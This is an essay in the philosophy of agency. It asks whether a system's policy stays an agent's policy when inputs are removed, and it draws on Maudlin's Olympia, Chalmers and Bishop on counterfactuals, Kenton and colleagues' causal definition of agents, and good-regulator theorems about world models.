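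The proof assumes that G(x) depends only on x. Suppose an action serves the goal only if the system eventually reaches cell 3. Then "right" serves the goal in cell 1 only because of what the system does in cell 2, so removing cell 2 can also prevent success.

Rewording the contrast condition won't make it survive every removal of inputs. Logicians have proved that a property expressible in first-order logic, the standard formal language for "all" and "some", survives every such removal only if it is equivalent to a claim about all inputs.

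If every restriction of an agent's policy is also an agent's policy, a behavioural criterion must count some very poor examples as agents. If the five-cell policy qualifies, so does its restriction to cell 1. Any system whose only possible input is cell 1 and whose only output is "right" has that restricted policy, so a switch glued in place to output "right" would count as an agent.

McGregor and colleagues examine a criterion called unique optimality. A policy is uniquely optimal for some goal and set of beliefs exactly when it is deterministic. A deterministic policy fixes the output for every history, so it remains deterministic when inputs are removed. No deterministic system therefore loses its agency under this criterion, but only because the criterion counts all deterministic systems as agents, including jammed machines.

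Of the four conditions for agency that Abel and colleagues use, adaptation is the most at risk when inputs are removed. If the restricted policy is constant, it is hard to see what change in behaviour an observer could count as adaptation. Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that the important thing is not whether a system is adaptive but what it is adaptive to. That suggests attributing agency relative to a set of inputs. The system on the line would then count as adapting to its position when the inputs are cells 2 and 4, but not when they are cells 1 and 2.

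### Twenty-seven ways to continue

A policy on a small domain can be extended to a larger one in many ways. Suppose we know only that a system goes right in cells 1 and 2 of five. It could take any of three actions in each of the other three cells, so 3³ = 27 policies on all five cells are consistent with what we know.

Only four of these 27 policies would take the system to one particular cell from anywhere on the line and keep it there. One is the original policy, another goes to cell 4, and the other two go to cell 5, where "right" and "stay" have the same effect. The remaining 23 include policies that go back and forth forever and policies that end in different cells depending on where they start. So even perfect behaviour on a subset of inputs doesn't guarantee that the policy behaves as well on the rest. Block's machine, for example, matches Aunt Bertha only in conversations that fit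 into an hour.

Restricting the inputs can also make a non-agent look optimal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, and calls it accidentally optimal. For that one pipe, no plug could stop the water better. A plumber who wanted to stop the water might pick a plug of the same size, but she would pick a bigger one for a wider pipe, while the rock would stay the same size.

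### Three ways to take inputs away

People may have quite different changes in mind when they talk about removing a system's inputs.

We can remove an input by shrinking the function's mathematical domain. The policy restricted to cells 1 and 2 has no output for cell 3, which is different from having the output "stay". This doesn't require changing any machine. For example, an engineer can describe the restricted policy by writing a manual that covers only cells 1 and 2.

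We can change the environment so that some inputs never occur. Suppose someone builds a wall between cells 2 and 3 and puts the system in cell 1. It moves to cell 2 and then pushes against the wall forever, much like the filings against the card. It will never observe cells 3, 4 or 5, but its policy still has entries for them, and if someone lifts it over the wall into cell 5 it will go left. (Removing the machinery behind those unused entries would be a further change.)

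We can also replace the missing outputs with a default. This gives a policy on all five cells, so it isn't a restriction, and the result depends on the default:

| Output in cells 3, 4 and 5 | What the system does |
|---|---|
| stay | reaches cell 3 from the left, but never moves if it starts in cell 4 or 5 |
| right | ends up in cell 5 from anywhere |
| left | ends up going back and forth between cells 2 and 3 |

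All three policies are among the 27 extensions. With "stay" or "left" as the default, the policy regains the contrast that the restriction lacks, but only because somebody chose that output for the removed inputs.

Physical interference usually falls under the second or third description. If someone tapes over a robot's camera, the robot's policy still takes a camera input, but that input is a black picture for as long as the tape stays on. The policy may specify a sensible response to black pictures.

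Shrinking a policy's domain can also mean that the policy leads the system out of it. Restricted to cells 1 and 2, the policy takes the system from cell 1 to cell 2 and then to cell 3, where it has no output. To run forever in the original surroundings, a restricted policy must never lead the system out of its domain. Nine subsets of the line meet this requirement. All of them contain cell 3, because the system always ends up there. Of the nine, the policy is constant only on cell 3 by itself. The restriction to cells 1 and 2 could govern a system permanently only if the surroundings changed too, for example if someone built the wall or kept carrying the system back to cell 1.

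McGregor and colleagues' definition of a policy already leaves out some cases of this kind. After each step, their transducer has a continuation for every possible input, but only for outputs it had some chance of producing. If a system never goes left in cell 1, its policy doesn't specify what it would do after going left there.

Their framework also covers an ordinary kind of restriction, the passing of time. Once a day is over, only histories that begin with that day's events can still occur. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy was optimal for some goal and set of beliefs, the part of it that still applies is optimal for an updated version of that goal and those beliefs. If there were a better way to continue, the system could have followed the old policy up to this point and then switched to the better one, so the old policy wouldn't have been optimal.

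This argument can fail for systems with limited memory. In the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver needs to take the second exit but can't remember passing any. The best policy is to turn off at each exit with probability 1/2. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the best memoryless policy for the rest of the road is to turn off for certain, but the driver still turns off only half the time, because switching would require remembering the first exit. So when the test is optimality within a system's limits, a policy can stop being optimal for the updated goal and beliefs just because time has passed.

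### Losing the evidence

Testing fewer cells also gives us less evidence, which we could mistake for a loss of agency. A toy calculation helps separate the two. It uses Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, but the numbers are not theirs. As before, the agents are five equally likely goals, one for each cell, and the devices are the 243 possible tables. The last column is for an observer who gives half the device weight to the three constant tables and spreads the other half evenly over all 243.

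| Cells tested | Actions | Goals that fit | Odds for an agent, all tables equal | Odds for an agent, constant tables favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 4 | 2.4 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 1 and 2 | right, right | 3 | 5.4 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 and 4 | right, left | 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 1 to 5 | all five | 1 | 48.6 to 1 | 97.2 to 1 |

For cells 1 and 2, for example, three of the five goals fit and one table in nine fits, so the odds are 3/5 divided by 1/9, or 5.4 to 1.

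The system could be the same in every row. If it is, the value fell from 48.6 to 2.4 because we tested one cell instead of five, and the system is no less an agent.

The odds of an agent don't consistently rise with contrast either. If all tables are equally likely, going right in both cells 1 and 2 is better evidence for an agent than going right in cell 2 and left in cell 4, although only the second pattern shows contrast. The first pattern fits three goals, while the second fits only the goal of cell 3. For an observer who expects many devices to be constant, the second pattern is the better evidence. Even one cell provides some evidence, because going right in cell 1 fits four of the five goals but only a third of the tables.

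MacDermott and colleagues treat their score as evidence of goal-directedness, so it too depends on how much there is to observe. The maximum score rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, with each choice between two actions, so a mouse that makes two such choices can score up to 1.39.

Removing inputs can raise their score as well as lower it. A mouse that always goes right scores 0 when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the cheese is always on the right, this mouse scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that looks for the cheese, because the goal now predicts both mice's behaviour perfectly.

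Kenton and colleagues see a limit of this kind in the approach of Orseau and colleagues. If a system makes a single choice between two options, a direct description of its policy is already very short, so a description in terms of a goal can't be shorter.

But we can lack evidence only if there is something left to learn. If the system still has its entries for cells 3, 4 and 5, we could learn more by testing them. If agency depends on mechanism, we could learn more about the mechanism. Suppose instead that agency depends only on the policy, and that cells 1 and 2 are its whole domain. Then we have already seen everything there is to see. If agency also requires contrast, this policy isn't an agent's, and that verdict doesn't result from a lack of evidence.

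### Who or what has lost its agency?

An opponent of behavioural criteria might say that this refutes them. A prisoner in a bare cell receives few inputs and has few ways to respond to them, but nobody thinks that she stops being an agent. On this objection, any behavioural criterion that implies she does is wrong.

A person locked in a room still counts as an agent under a criterion that covers her responses to every possible input. Closing the door changes her environment but not her policy, so she would still respond sensibly to an unlocked door, a fire or a letter from her lawyer. The objection that she would stop counting as an agent works only against a criterion that judges her by what she has actually done.

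Refuting a behavioural criterion for agency requires a system that is clearly an agent even though its input domain is tiny. Kenton and colleagues give an example that comes close. A mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and has to go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the ground is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. The mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its policy within one trial is a single action, going right.

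"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The mouse still counts as an agent under this definition, because it would go left if the cheese were usually on the left and it knew this. The mouse might learn where the cheese usually is by playing the game many times. But then the results of earlier games are inputs, and its policy over the whole series gives clearly different actions for different inputs. A behaviourist can therefore accept that the mouse is an agent and reply that a single game was the wrong domain for judging its policy.

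Whether a system adapts to a change therefore depends largely on whether the change comes before or after the system settles on its policy. The mouse can learn to go left if someone moves the cheese for every game, but it goes right as usual if someone moves the cheese only once, after the mouse has finished learning. Similarly, a thermostat keeps switching its heater on in the cold even if someone has rewired the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself isn't an agent, but that the thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. They say much the same about reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't. An observer who considers only the finished system therefore leaves out most of the inputs to which the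 designers or the training process were adapting.

We could also say that only systems have agency, so a function has none to lose when inputs are removed. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* treats agency as a capacity and behaviour as its manifestation. On that account, a brain has no less capacity for agency when its body can't carry out the actions it intends. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* describes a robotic gripper that fits this view. It estimates where an object is, models how its grasp will move the object, and adjusts its grasp after successes and failures. If every object on an assembly line arrives in exactly the same position, the gripper may make the same movement all day, but it still has its model.

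This seems right as a view about systems, but whether the restricted function is still an agent's function depends on what "an agent's policy" means. If it means a policy that at least one agent has, the restriction to cells 1 and 2 qualifies under a structural criterion, because an engineer could build a planner that takes only those two inputs. If it means a policy that only agents have, the restriction fails, because the always-right device could have the same policy when restricted to the same cells. The matching question raises the same issue about a planner and a stuck switch with the same policy. A smaller domain makes it easier to build a non-agent that matches, and for a single input, a switch glued in one position is enough.

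### Degrees and thresholds

The discussion so far has treated agency as all or nothing. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) suggests thinking of it as having several dimensions, each more or less developed. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, names five: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the surrounding world directly, long-term planning, and acting for reasons. If agency comes in degrees, losing a few inputs could reduce it slightly.

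Different dimensions may also shrink at different rates. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats the complexity of a system's goals as one dimension, and counts "achieve X without letting Y happen" as more complex than "achieve X". Suppose a robot fetches water and avoids waking the baby. If we remove every input in which the baby is asleep, the remaining policy is that of a robot that only fetches water. The robot fetches water as well as before, but we can no longer find the more complex goal in its policy.

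This is plausible for large domains and fits how people talk about simple and sophisticated agents, but a difficulty remains for the smallest domains. On a single input, the system on the line and the always-right device have the same policy, so any behavioural measure must assign them the same degree of agency. If that degree is zero, agency disappeared at some point as inputs were removed. If it is above zero, the glued switch has a little agency too, which may be acceptable to someone who already credits thermostats with some.

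Others prefer a threshold. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts a system as an agent only if five elements are at least partly present in its organisation. Further elements determine only its degree of agency. A threshold for inputs runs into the sorites problem, the puzzle about how many grains make a heap. A person's policy has so many possible inputs that removing one could surely never turn an agent's policy into a non-agent's. But if no single removal does, we can keep removing inputs until one is left, and the constant function on that input must also be an agent's.

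For the contrast condition, at least, one of the steps makes the difference. If we remove cells 5, 4 and 3 from the line in that order, the policy keeps its contrast until we remove cell 3, and then loses it completely. But this threshold is so low that an ordinary light switch passes it. Anyone who requires *enough* contrast, or sensible responses to *enough* situations, has to say how much is enough, and any exact number will look arbitrary. This vagueness is no worse than that of "tall" or "heap", and it doesn't show that agency is unreal. The threshold in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* avoids the puzzle about inputs because it concerns how the system organises its behaviour, so a system that loses inputs but keeps its organisation moves no closer to that threshold.

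### Does the right structure guarantee the rest?

*Behavior versus structure* claims that agent-like behaviour on a subset of inputs need not generalise, but that an agent-like structure does imply agent-like behaviour in general. The 27 policies show that the first claim is right, but the second needs more care.

The planner from the comparison with lookup tables picks the action that its world model predicts will end nearest cell 3. Suppose the model is correct for cells 1, 2 and 3 but swaps left and right in cells 4 and 5. In cell 4 the model predicts that "right" leads to cell 3, so the planner goes right and arrives in cell 5. There the model predicts that "right" leads to cell 4, so the planner keeps choosing "right" and stays at the end of the line forever.

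This planner has and uses a world model, a planning module and a representation of its goal. Its policy is the same as the original system's on cells 1, 2 and 3, but it never reaches its goal from cells 4 and 5. The toy calculation gives odds of 5.4 to 1 that it is an agent if we test only cells 1, 2 and 3, but no chance if we test all five, because none of the five goals would lead an agent to act as it does. Orseau and colleagues' full method is less strict, because it allows for mistakes and for agents with imperfect models of their environment.

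The planner's behaviour in cells 4 and 5 is still agent-like in the sense that it does the best thing according to its beliefs. McGregor and colleagues explicitly allow the beliefs they attribute to a system to be false of its real surroundings. But they also show that every policy is optimal for some goal and set of beliefs, so agent-like behaviour in this sense generalises in every system, with or without a planner inside. A planner's structure doesn't guarantee agent-like behaviour if the term means reaching goals.

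Structure narrows down the possible policies when the model is right. A planner that pursues one cell with a correct model of the whole line, and goes right in cells 1 and 2, can have only four policies instead of 27. But if its model may be wrong in any way about cells 3, 4 and 5, all 27 are possible. So the guarantee depends mostly on the model being accurate. How the planner stores the model may also matter. A single rule, such as "right adds one", applies in cell 4 just as it does in cell 1, so someone who has checked it on the left has some reason to trust it on the right. If the model is a list of separate facts about each cell, it can easily be wrong about one cell and completely right about another.

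Even a perfect model does not determine which goal the system will pursue. Whether the goal is to reach cell 3, 4 or 5, the system should go right in cells 1 and 2. An observer who has seen it act only in those two cells, and knows that it is a planner with a correct model, can be confident that it will head for some goal but not that it will stop in cell 3. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals, unlike spurious ones, may continue to predict its behaviour well when circumstances change.

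jbkjr reaches a similar conclusion in reply to Rohin Shah, who had objected that a good fit with past behaviour doesn't explain why the fit should continue. We could require an account of a system's goals to predict its behaviour in new circumstances as well. To build such an account, jbkjr concedes, we need further assumptions about the system's cognitive architecture, and the account should follow the real causes of its behaviour as closely as possible. On the line, those assumptions would have to cover the planner's model of cells 4 and 5 as well as the fact that it plans.

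A planner that learns does better. Suppose it starts in cell 4 with the same mistaken model and goes right. Its model predicts cell 3, but it sees cell 5, so it corrects the model, goes left twice and reaches its goal in three moves instead of one. This is the best case for the claim that structure generalises, because the planner can reach its goal without an accurate model of places it has never been, provided it can detect and correct its errors. It also has to survive those errors. If cell 5 were a pit, the planner would fall in before it could correct its model.

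## Does it matter how a system would respond to inputs it never receives?

A planner that starts in cell 1 goes right twice and then stays in cell 3, so its instructions for cells 4 and 5 never run. Suppose an engineer knows that nobody will ever move it, and deletes those instructions to save memory. In each cell the planner also compares three actions, and its program includes lines for the cases where an action it doesn't take would have scored best. Those lines never run either, so she deletes them too. The comparison and the sensor then have no effect, so she can remove both. This leaves a timer that outputs "right", "right", and then "stay" at every later step.

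Throughout these changes, the machine moves exactly as it would have without them. But if someone starts the timer in cell 4, it will go to cell 5 and stay there. Unlike a restricted function, the timer still has an output in cell 4, though not a useful one.

The timer looks much less like an agent than the planner. If it isn't one, the machine lost its agency because the engineer removed parts that did nothing or made no difference to the machine's behaviour. Philosophers have argued about whether idle parts can matter in this way, mostly in connection with consciousness.

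### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues against the view that a system is conscious because it runs the right program. He tries to show that three claims can't all be true:

- Any machine that runs a certain program on certain data will have a particular experience, such as a toothache.
- A system has experiences only if it performs some non-trivial computation.
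- Two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity have the same experiences during that time, if they have any.

He thinks someone who explains consciousness by computation has to accept the first two. The third implies that an object that never interacts with a system can't affect the system's experience.

Maudlin then asks how little a machine could do while still running the program. He starts with Klara, a machine of any design that runs it and stores its data in a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. At each step, Klara reads a trough, fills it, empties it or leaves it alone, and moves to another. He builds a lazier machine in three stages:

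1. Rearrange the troughs so that, on one particular run, Klara visits them from left to right. If Klara would return to an earlier trough, put a new one next in line and connect the two with a pipe, so that they always have the same contents.
2. Replace Klara with an arm that travels along the row. A hose on the arm fills the troughs that Klara would have filled, and the arm knocks out the drain plugs of those that Klara would have emptied.
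3. Put a float in each trough, with a latch that holds it at the expected level until the arm arrives. Chain each float to a complete copy of Klara, with a wooden block jamming its gears in the state that Klara would have reached by that step.

After the second stage, the arm makes the right changes on this run, but it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't running the program. The third stage corrects this. If a trough has unexpected contents, its float pulls out a block, and a copy of Klara takes over from the arm. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia.

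Olympia now responds to any data as Klara would, so it runs the program. But when it receives the expected data, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays frozen. The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache. The third claim then implies that the arm would have one even without the copies, because the physical activity would be the same. But the arm alone computes nothing of interest, so the second claim implies that it can't have a toothache.

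Maudlin argues that the copies don't change Olympia's activity, even though they change what would have happened if the data had been different. Likewise, if someone removes a few pins from a pinball machine that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, although a ball launched differently might now go somewhere else. He also imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the frozen gears of each copy of Klara, where it touches nothing. The gears would jam against the metal if a wooden block came out, so adding the metal would mean that Olympia no longer runs the program. If Olympia had a toothache, it is hard to believe that adding the metal could end it.

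Maudlin makes the same point about brains. If two recordings showed the same neurons firing in the same pattern, researchers would infer that the person had the same experience both times. They wouldn't change their minds on learning that someone had cut an unused connection between the recordings.

In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle replies that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the computations that actually take place. One could use this distinction to argue that experience depends on the computation a machine is carrying out at the time. Klara and Olympia might then differ in experience even though they respond in the same way to all data. But this view abandons the first claim, because Olympia runs the program too.

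### Rocks and clockwork robots

Another argument about idle structure began with Hilary Putnam's claim that a rock runs every program that takes no inputs and has exactly one next state for each state. Suppose such a program alternates between states A and B. A rock's exact physical state is always changing, so we can divide seven minutes of its history into seven stages. If we label the odd stages A and the even ones B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA. If Putnam is right and running the right program is enough for a mind, rocks might have minds.

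Chalmers (1996) answers in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that the rock matches only one run of the program. To implement a program, a system must be able to make all the program's transitions, including those that never occur. If state C leads to state D in the program, the system must be one that would have gone into D if it had been in C. Chalmers says a wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it wouldn't be a cognitive system, because "cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way".

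Chalmers also finds that giving the right output for every possible input isn't enough to implement a program. One of his examples is a program that checks whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the result. A simple device that always outputs 0 has the same policy. If this device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, we can label its states so that it counts as implementing the prime-tester. Chalmers avoids this by requiring the program's components to correspond to separate regions of the system, which must affect one another as the components do. Implementation then depends on what would have happened if one region, such as a neuron, had been in a different state, which a policy doesn't specify, as well as on what would have happened with different inputs.

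Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies that transitions that never happen can't affect experience. He uses Alan Turing's example of a wheel that turns a third of a circle every second unless a brake is on. If we know the brake will stay off, the wheel just repeats positions 1, 2, 3. A milometer counting from 1 to 6 goes through the same sequence if we relabel 4, 5 and 6 as 1, 2 and 3.

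Bishop then imagines a robot that looks at an unchanging red square and repeatedly reports its colour. He grants for the sake of argument that the robot's program gives it a vivid experience of red. An engineer deletes the branches of the program that the robot never takes, one at a time, until the robot can only follow a single fixed sequence of states. If the final robot has no experience of red, then deleting instructions that were never going to run must have made the experience fade or vanish at some stage. Bishop finds this implausible. He concludes that if the original robot has experiences, so does the final one, and so does any ordinary physical object that we can match to the same sequence of states. He takes this to count against explaining experience in terms of programs.

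According to Bishop, Chalmers objected that the original robot is sensitive to its input and the clockwork one isn't. Bishop replies by supposing that the link from the original robot's camera breaks, leaving a red square permanently in its image store. The robot now reports red whatever is in front of it, but Bishop argues that its experience should be the same because its program reads the same numbers as before. This isn't enough to answer the objection, because the damaged robot would still report green if a green square somehow got into its image store. Its program is no longer sensitive to the room but is as sensitive to the store as before, while the clockwork robot would report red whatever the store contained.

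*Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, a talk replying to Bishop, rejects a conclusion it attributes to him, that computational explanations make experience depend on non-physical differences. A good reason to reject it is that the deleted instructions were stored in the robot's memory, so deleting them is a physical change. Maudlin can accept this, because he grants that what a system would have done depends on its whole physical state and denies only that the idle parts of that state can affect an experience happening now.

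### Capacities and occasions

It is much less strange for agency to depend on idle parts. A sleeping woman is still an agent, partly because of what she would do if a fire alarm woke her. But she isn't in pain just because she would be in pain if she woke up. Two smoke alarms can both stay silent all day, but if one has no battery, only the other is working. If being an agent means being able to respond to circumstances in pursuit of a goal, agency is a similar capacity.

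Maudlin anticipates this reply for intelligence and understanding. He agrees that they are more like capacities than a toothache is, but points out that people exercise capacities on particular occasions. Suppose Olympia's arm carries out the steps that solve a problem. He thinks the reply has the absurd implication that Olympia solves it intelligently without the extra metal between the gears but stupidly with the metal in place, though it makes exactly the same movements.

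We can test his objection on the line of five cells. One system has a script that lists the cells it should observe (1, 2, 3, 3 and so on) and outputs "right", "right", "stay", "stay". It also has a planner that stays off unless the system observes something that doesn't match the list. This system has the same policy as an ordinary planner, but when it starts in cell 1, its planner never runs. A second system is identical, except that the wire that would switch its planner on has been cut.

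| System | Started in cell 1 | Started in cell 4 | What produces the moves from cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | reaches cell 3 | reaches cell 3 | planning |
| Script with planner on standby | reaches cell 3 | reaches cell 3 | the script |
| Script with the wire cut | reaches cell 3 | ends in cell 5 | the script |

A behavioural criterion has to treat the ordinary planner and the standby system alike. If we look only at what causes the moves from cell 1, we instead group the two scripted systems together. Anyone who thinks agency depends on structure therefore has to say whether they mean all of a system's structure or only the part it is using.

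Whether a system is an agent is probably a separate question from whether it went right *in order to* reach cell 3. The first depends on what the system can do, so cutting the wire may matter. The second depends on what produced the move, and the wire played no part in that. The standby planner is much like a pilot who dozes while the autopilot flies, with an alarm set to wake her if anything goes wrong. If someone disconnects the alarm, the plane keeps to the same course in the same way, but the passengers are less safe. Separating the two questions removes most of the absurdity, because we don't have to say that the metal between the gears changes how Olympia solved the problem.

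Maudlin doesn't conclude that counterfactuals are irrelevant to the mind. He suggests that running a certain program may be necessary for intelligence, provided that the system's actual activity is what makes the counterfactuals true. The ordinary planner comes closer to meeting this condition than the standby system, because the same comparison that makes it go right in cell 1 would make it go left in cell 4.

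### If actions had different effects

We can also ask how a system would respond if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy to such a change, and they turn this definition into an experimental procedure. In the example of the mouse on ice, the ordinary variables are the direction the mouse chooses, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a *mechanism*, which determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese usually is. The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the policy changes. If the cheese is usually on the right but the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the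 wrong way, the mouse should switch to going left, provided it has had a chance to learn that the ice has changed.

Further experiments separate ends from means. If the mouse's position stops affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If its choices stop affecting its position, it will stop adapting to the location of the cheese as well, which shows that it had been adapting for the sake of what its choices would bring about. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly, but only under strong assumptions, such as that agents always choose optimally and can respond to every change the experimenter makes.

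Like the thermostat, the five-row table for the line of cells fails the test by itself but passes together with its designer. If someone crosses the wires to the motor, the table still returns "right" in cell 1, whereas an engineer who knew about the wires would have swapped "left" and "right" when she wrote it. But if the table came into existence by cosmic accident, as Block imagined for his conversation machine, there is no engineer to include. Two tables can therefore be identical even though only one has an agent in its history. This is a problem for anyone who wants to classify a machine by examining it alone, but it helps to explain why a designed table works so well.

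In an online discussion of the definition by Kenton and colleagues, a co-author says that a spinal reflex similarly inherits its agency from evolution. The co-author hopes to distinguish such cases from "proper agents" like people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. A commenter objects that nothing in a physical system marks which part is the policy, and asks whether a reflex even has one. The co-author answers that repeated trials provide a natural division, because mechanisms can change between trials but stay fixed within each one. Another critic points out that a person may change her whole policy in response to a single event. This makes the division less clear for the systems that seem most like agents.

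Some planners also fail the test, and some tables pass it. A planner with a fixed model fails because it keeps choosing "right" in cell 1 after someone crosses the wires, since its model still predicts that this leads to cell 2. A planner that learns will choose "right", notice that it is still in cell 1, correct its model and choose "left". A huge table that stores this learner's action for every history of inputs will also return "left" after receiving cell 1 as its input twice in a row. Any experiment that informs the learner through its inputs will have the same result for the table.

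In these experiments, the causal definition works as a behavioural criterion, because the policy already includes how the system responds to evidence about its own effects. It becomes a structural criterion if the change reaches the system in some way other than through this evidence, for example when an engineer edits the planner's model directly.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* builds on the same definition but adds a condition about the system's internals. To have what the paper calls functional agency, a system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. For example, a robotic gripper can adapt when one of its fingers becomes less responsive to commands. The huge table adapts as well as the learner, so the only requirement it could fail is representing how its actions relate to outcomes. Whether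 it fails depends on whether the mechanism must use that representation or an observer only needs to be able to recover it.

### Agents that can't act

Some systems seem to have a capacity they can't show, unlike Olympia's arm, which does the right thing without the capacity behind it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* uses such cases to argue that behaviour alone is not enough to determine agency. For example, the best poker player at a table may lose because of bad cards, though she would probably have won with better ones. The paper also warns that inferring agency only from outward behaviour is circular, because behaviour in effect becomes what we mean by agency, and good mimics will then count as agents.

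The poker player is a problem only if we judge her by her record, since her policy covers every hand and every sequence of bets. The paper also says that systems with the same outward behaviour can have very different mechanisms. Its example compares agents that try to keep many possible actions open with agents that maximise a reward. Both can perform equally well, but the first kind, according to the paper, behaves in far more diverse ways. The two kinds of agent therefore have different policies, and a behavioural criterion could distinguish them.

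The paper's own necessary condition for agency is that a system's activity must change how the system transforms its inputs. This is a condition on the system's mechanism. The huge table always applies the same rule, looking up the history so far, yet its outputs match those of a learner whose way of responding keeps changing.

A fully paralysed person who still forms intentions is a harder case for behaviourists, because the person makes no visible response to any input. If a policy maps sights and sounds to movements, this person has the same constant policy as a statue.

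Chalmers faces a similar objection about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. He replies that we can count stimulation of the optic nerve or visual cortex as the input, and treat outputs in the same way. The person's brain would still respond appropriately if those signals arrived, even though none do now. A behaviourist can likewise say that the brain's full policy still includes all the right responses.

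Whether an obstacle removes a system's agency or only hides it then depends on which side of the system's boundary the obstacle is on. A locked door is outside the prisoner, so it doesn't change her policy. A cut motor nerve changes the policy of her body but not of her brain. The metal between the gears is inside Olympia, so it changes Olympia's policy. But if we draw the boundary around one frozen copy of Klara and leave out the wood and metal that jam it, that copy still has its whole policy. So if Klara is an agent, the disabled Olympia contains many agents that are prevented from acting.

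This reply creates a problem for the behaviourist. The body and the brain each have a policy, so the behaviourist needs a further reason to judge the person by her brain's. The obvious reason is that the brain is where she weighs her options and makes her plans, which is a fact about structure. The behaviourist could also move the boundary further in, to single regions of the brain and then to single neurons, but a list of how each part responds to the others would then be a description of the mechanism. Chalmers offers this as an alternative answer to the objection, since a brain can have a complex organisation of interacting parts even if we don't describe it as having inputs or outputs.

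## How broad must competence be before behaviour reveals a world model?

The theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) became influential, but it proves much less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby tried to prove something like the intuitive idea that any controller that keeps reaching its goal must somehow know how its surroundings work.

### The good regulator theorem

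Conant and Ashby consider a *regulator*, such as an airport's control tower, and a system that it regulates, such as the traffic round the airport. The regulator's response and the state of the system together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal, in their sense, if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible. They measure this by *entropy*, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes become more mixed. (Strictly, a tower that caused a crash every time would also do perfectly.)

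The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes brings about outcome A and sometimes outcome B. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always bringing about whichever of the two is more common overall, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in each state, and if several responses lead to that outcome, only one is necessary. Removing the others leaves a function from states of the system to responses. Conant and Ashby count any regulator with such a function as a model of the system, though they acknowledge that an optimal regulator may not be a model if it is needlessly complicated.

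This is a very weak notion of a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the function may be constant. For example, an umbrella fixed open over a garden table keeps the table dry in all weather, and its response never changes. By this definition the umbrella is a model of the weather, although nobody could use it to make a forecast. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof lets the regulator observe the system's state directly, so a regulator that copied its input to its output could also count as a model.

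In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues agree that the original theorem falls short and prove a different one. They define a good regulator as a system that, given a suitable start, can keep itself and its surroundings within a set of acceptable states indefinitely. An observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently as inputs arrive. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer could credit the umbrella with the belief that any weather is possible, which no input would require it to change.

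Success at one task therefore guarantees very little. Richens and colleagues ask what follows if a system succeeds at many.

### Goals as inputs

Their environment has a finite number of states. In each state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a *transition probability*. The system can observe its current state, it has at least two actions, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The line of five cells meets these conditions. Suppose that cell 2 has a slippery floor, so that "right" moves the system to cell 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it in cell 2. In this setting, a world model is a reasonably accurate estimate of every transition probability, which is enough to predict the effects of any plan.

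The simplest goals are to be in certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal can combine several of these as subgoals to achieve in order, and the number of subgoals is its *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either make a series of repairs to a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal with alternatives is the depth of its longest alternative.

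A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a history and a goal as inputs and gives an action. The policy of heading for cell 3 might be what remains of a much larger function after someone removes every goal except reaching cell 3. Limiting the goals a system accepts restricts its policy, just as removing cells does.

Richens and colleagues describe a system's competence with two numbers, a maximum goal depth n and a *failure rate* δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the system's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible policy achieves such a goal with probability 0.8, a system with δ = 0.25 must achieve it with probability at least 0.6. The definition does not depend on how the system chooses its actions.

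Their first theorem is that an observer can estimate every transition probability from the policy of such a system, provided the policy is deterministic and n is greater than 1. If p is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

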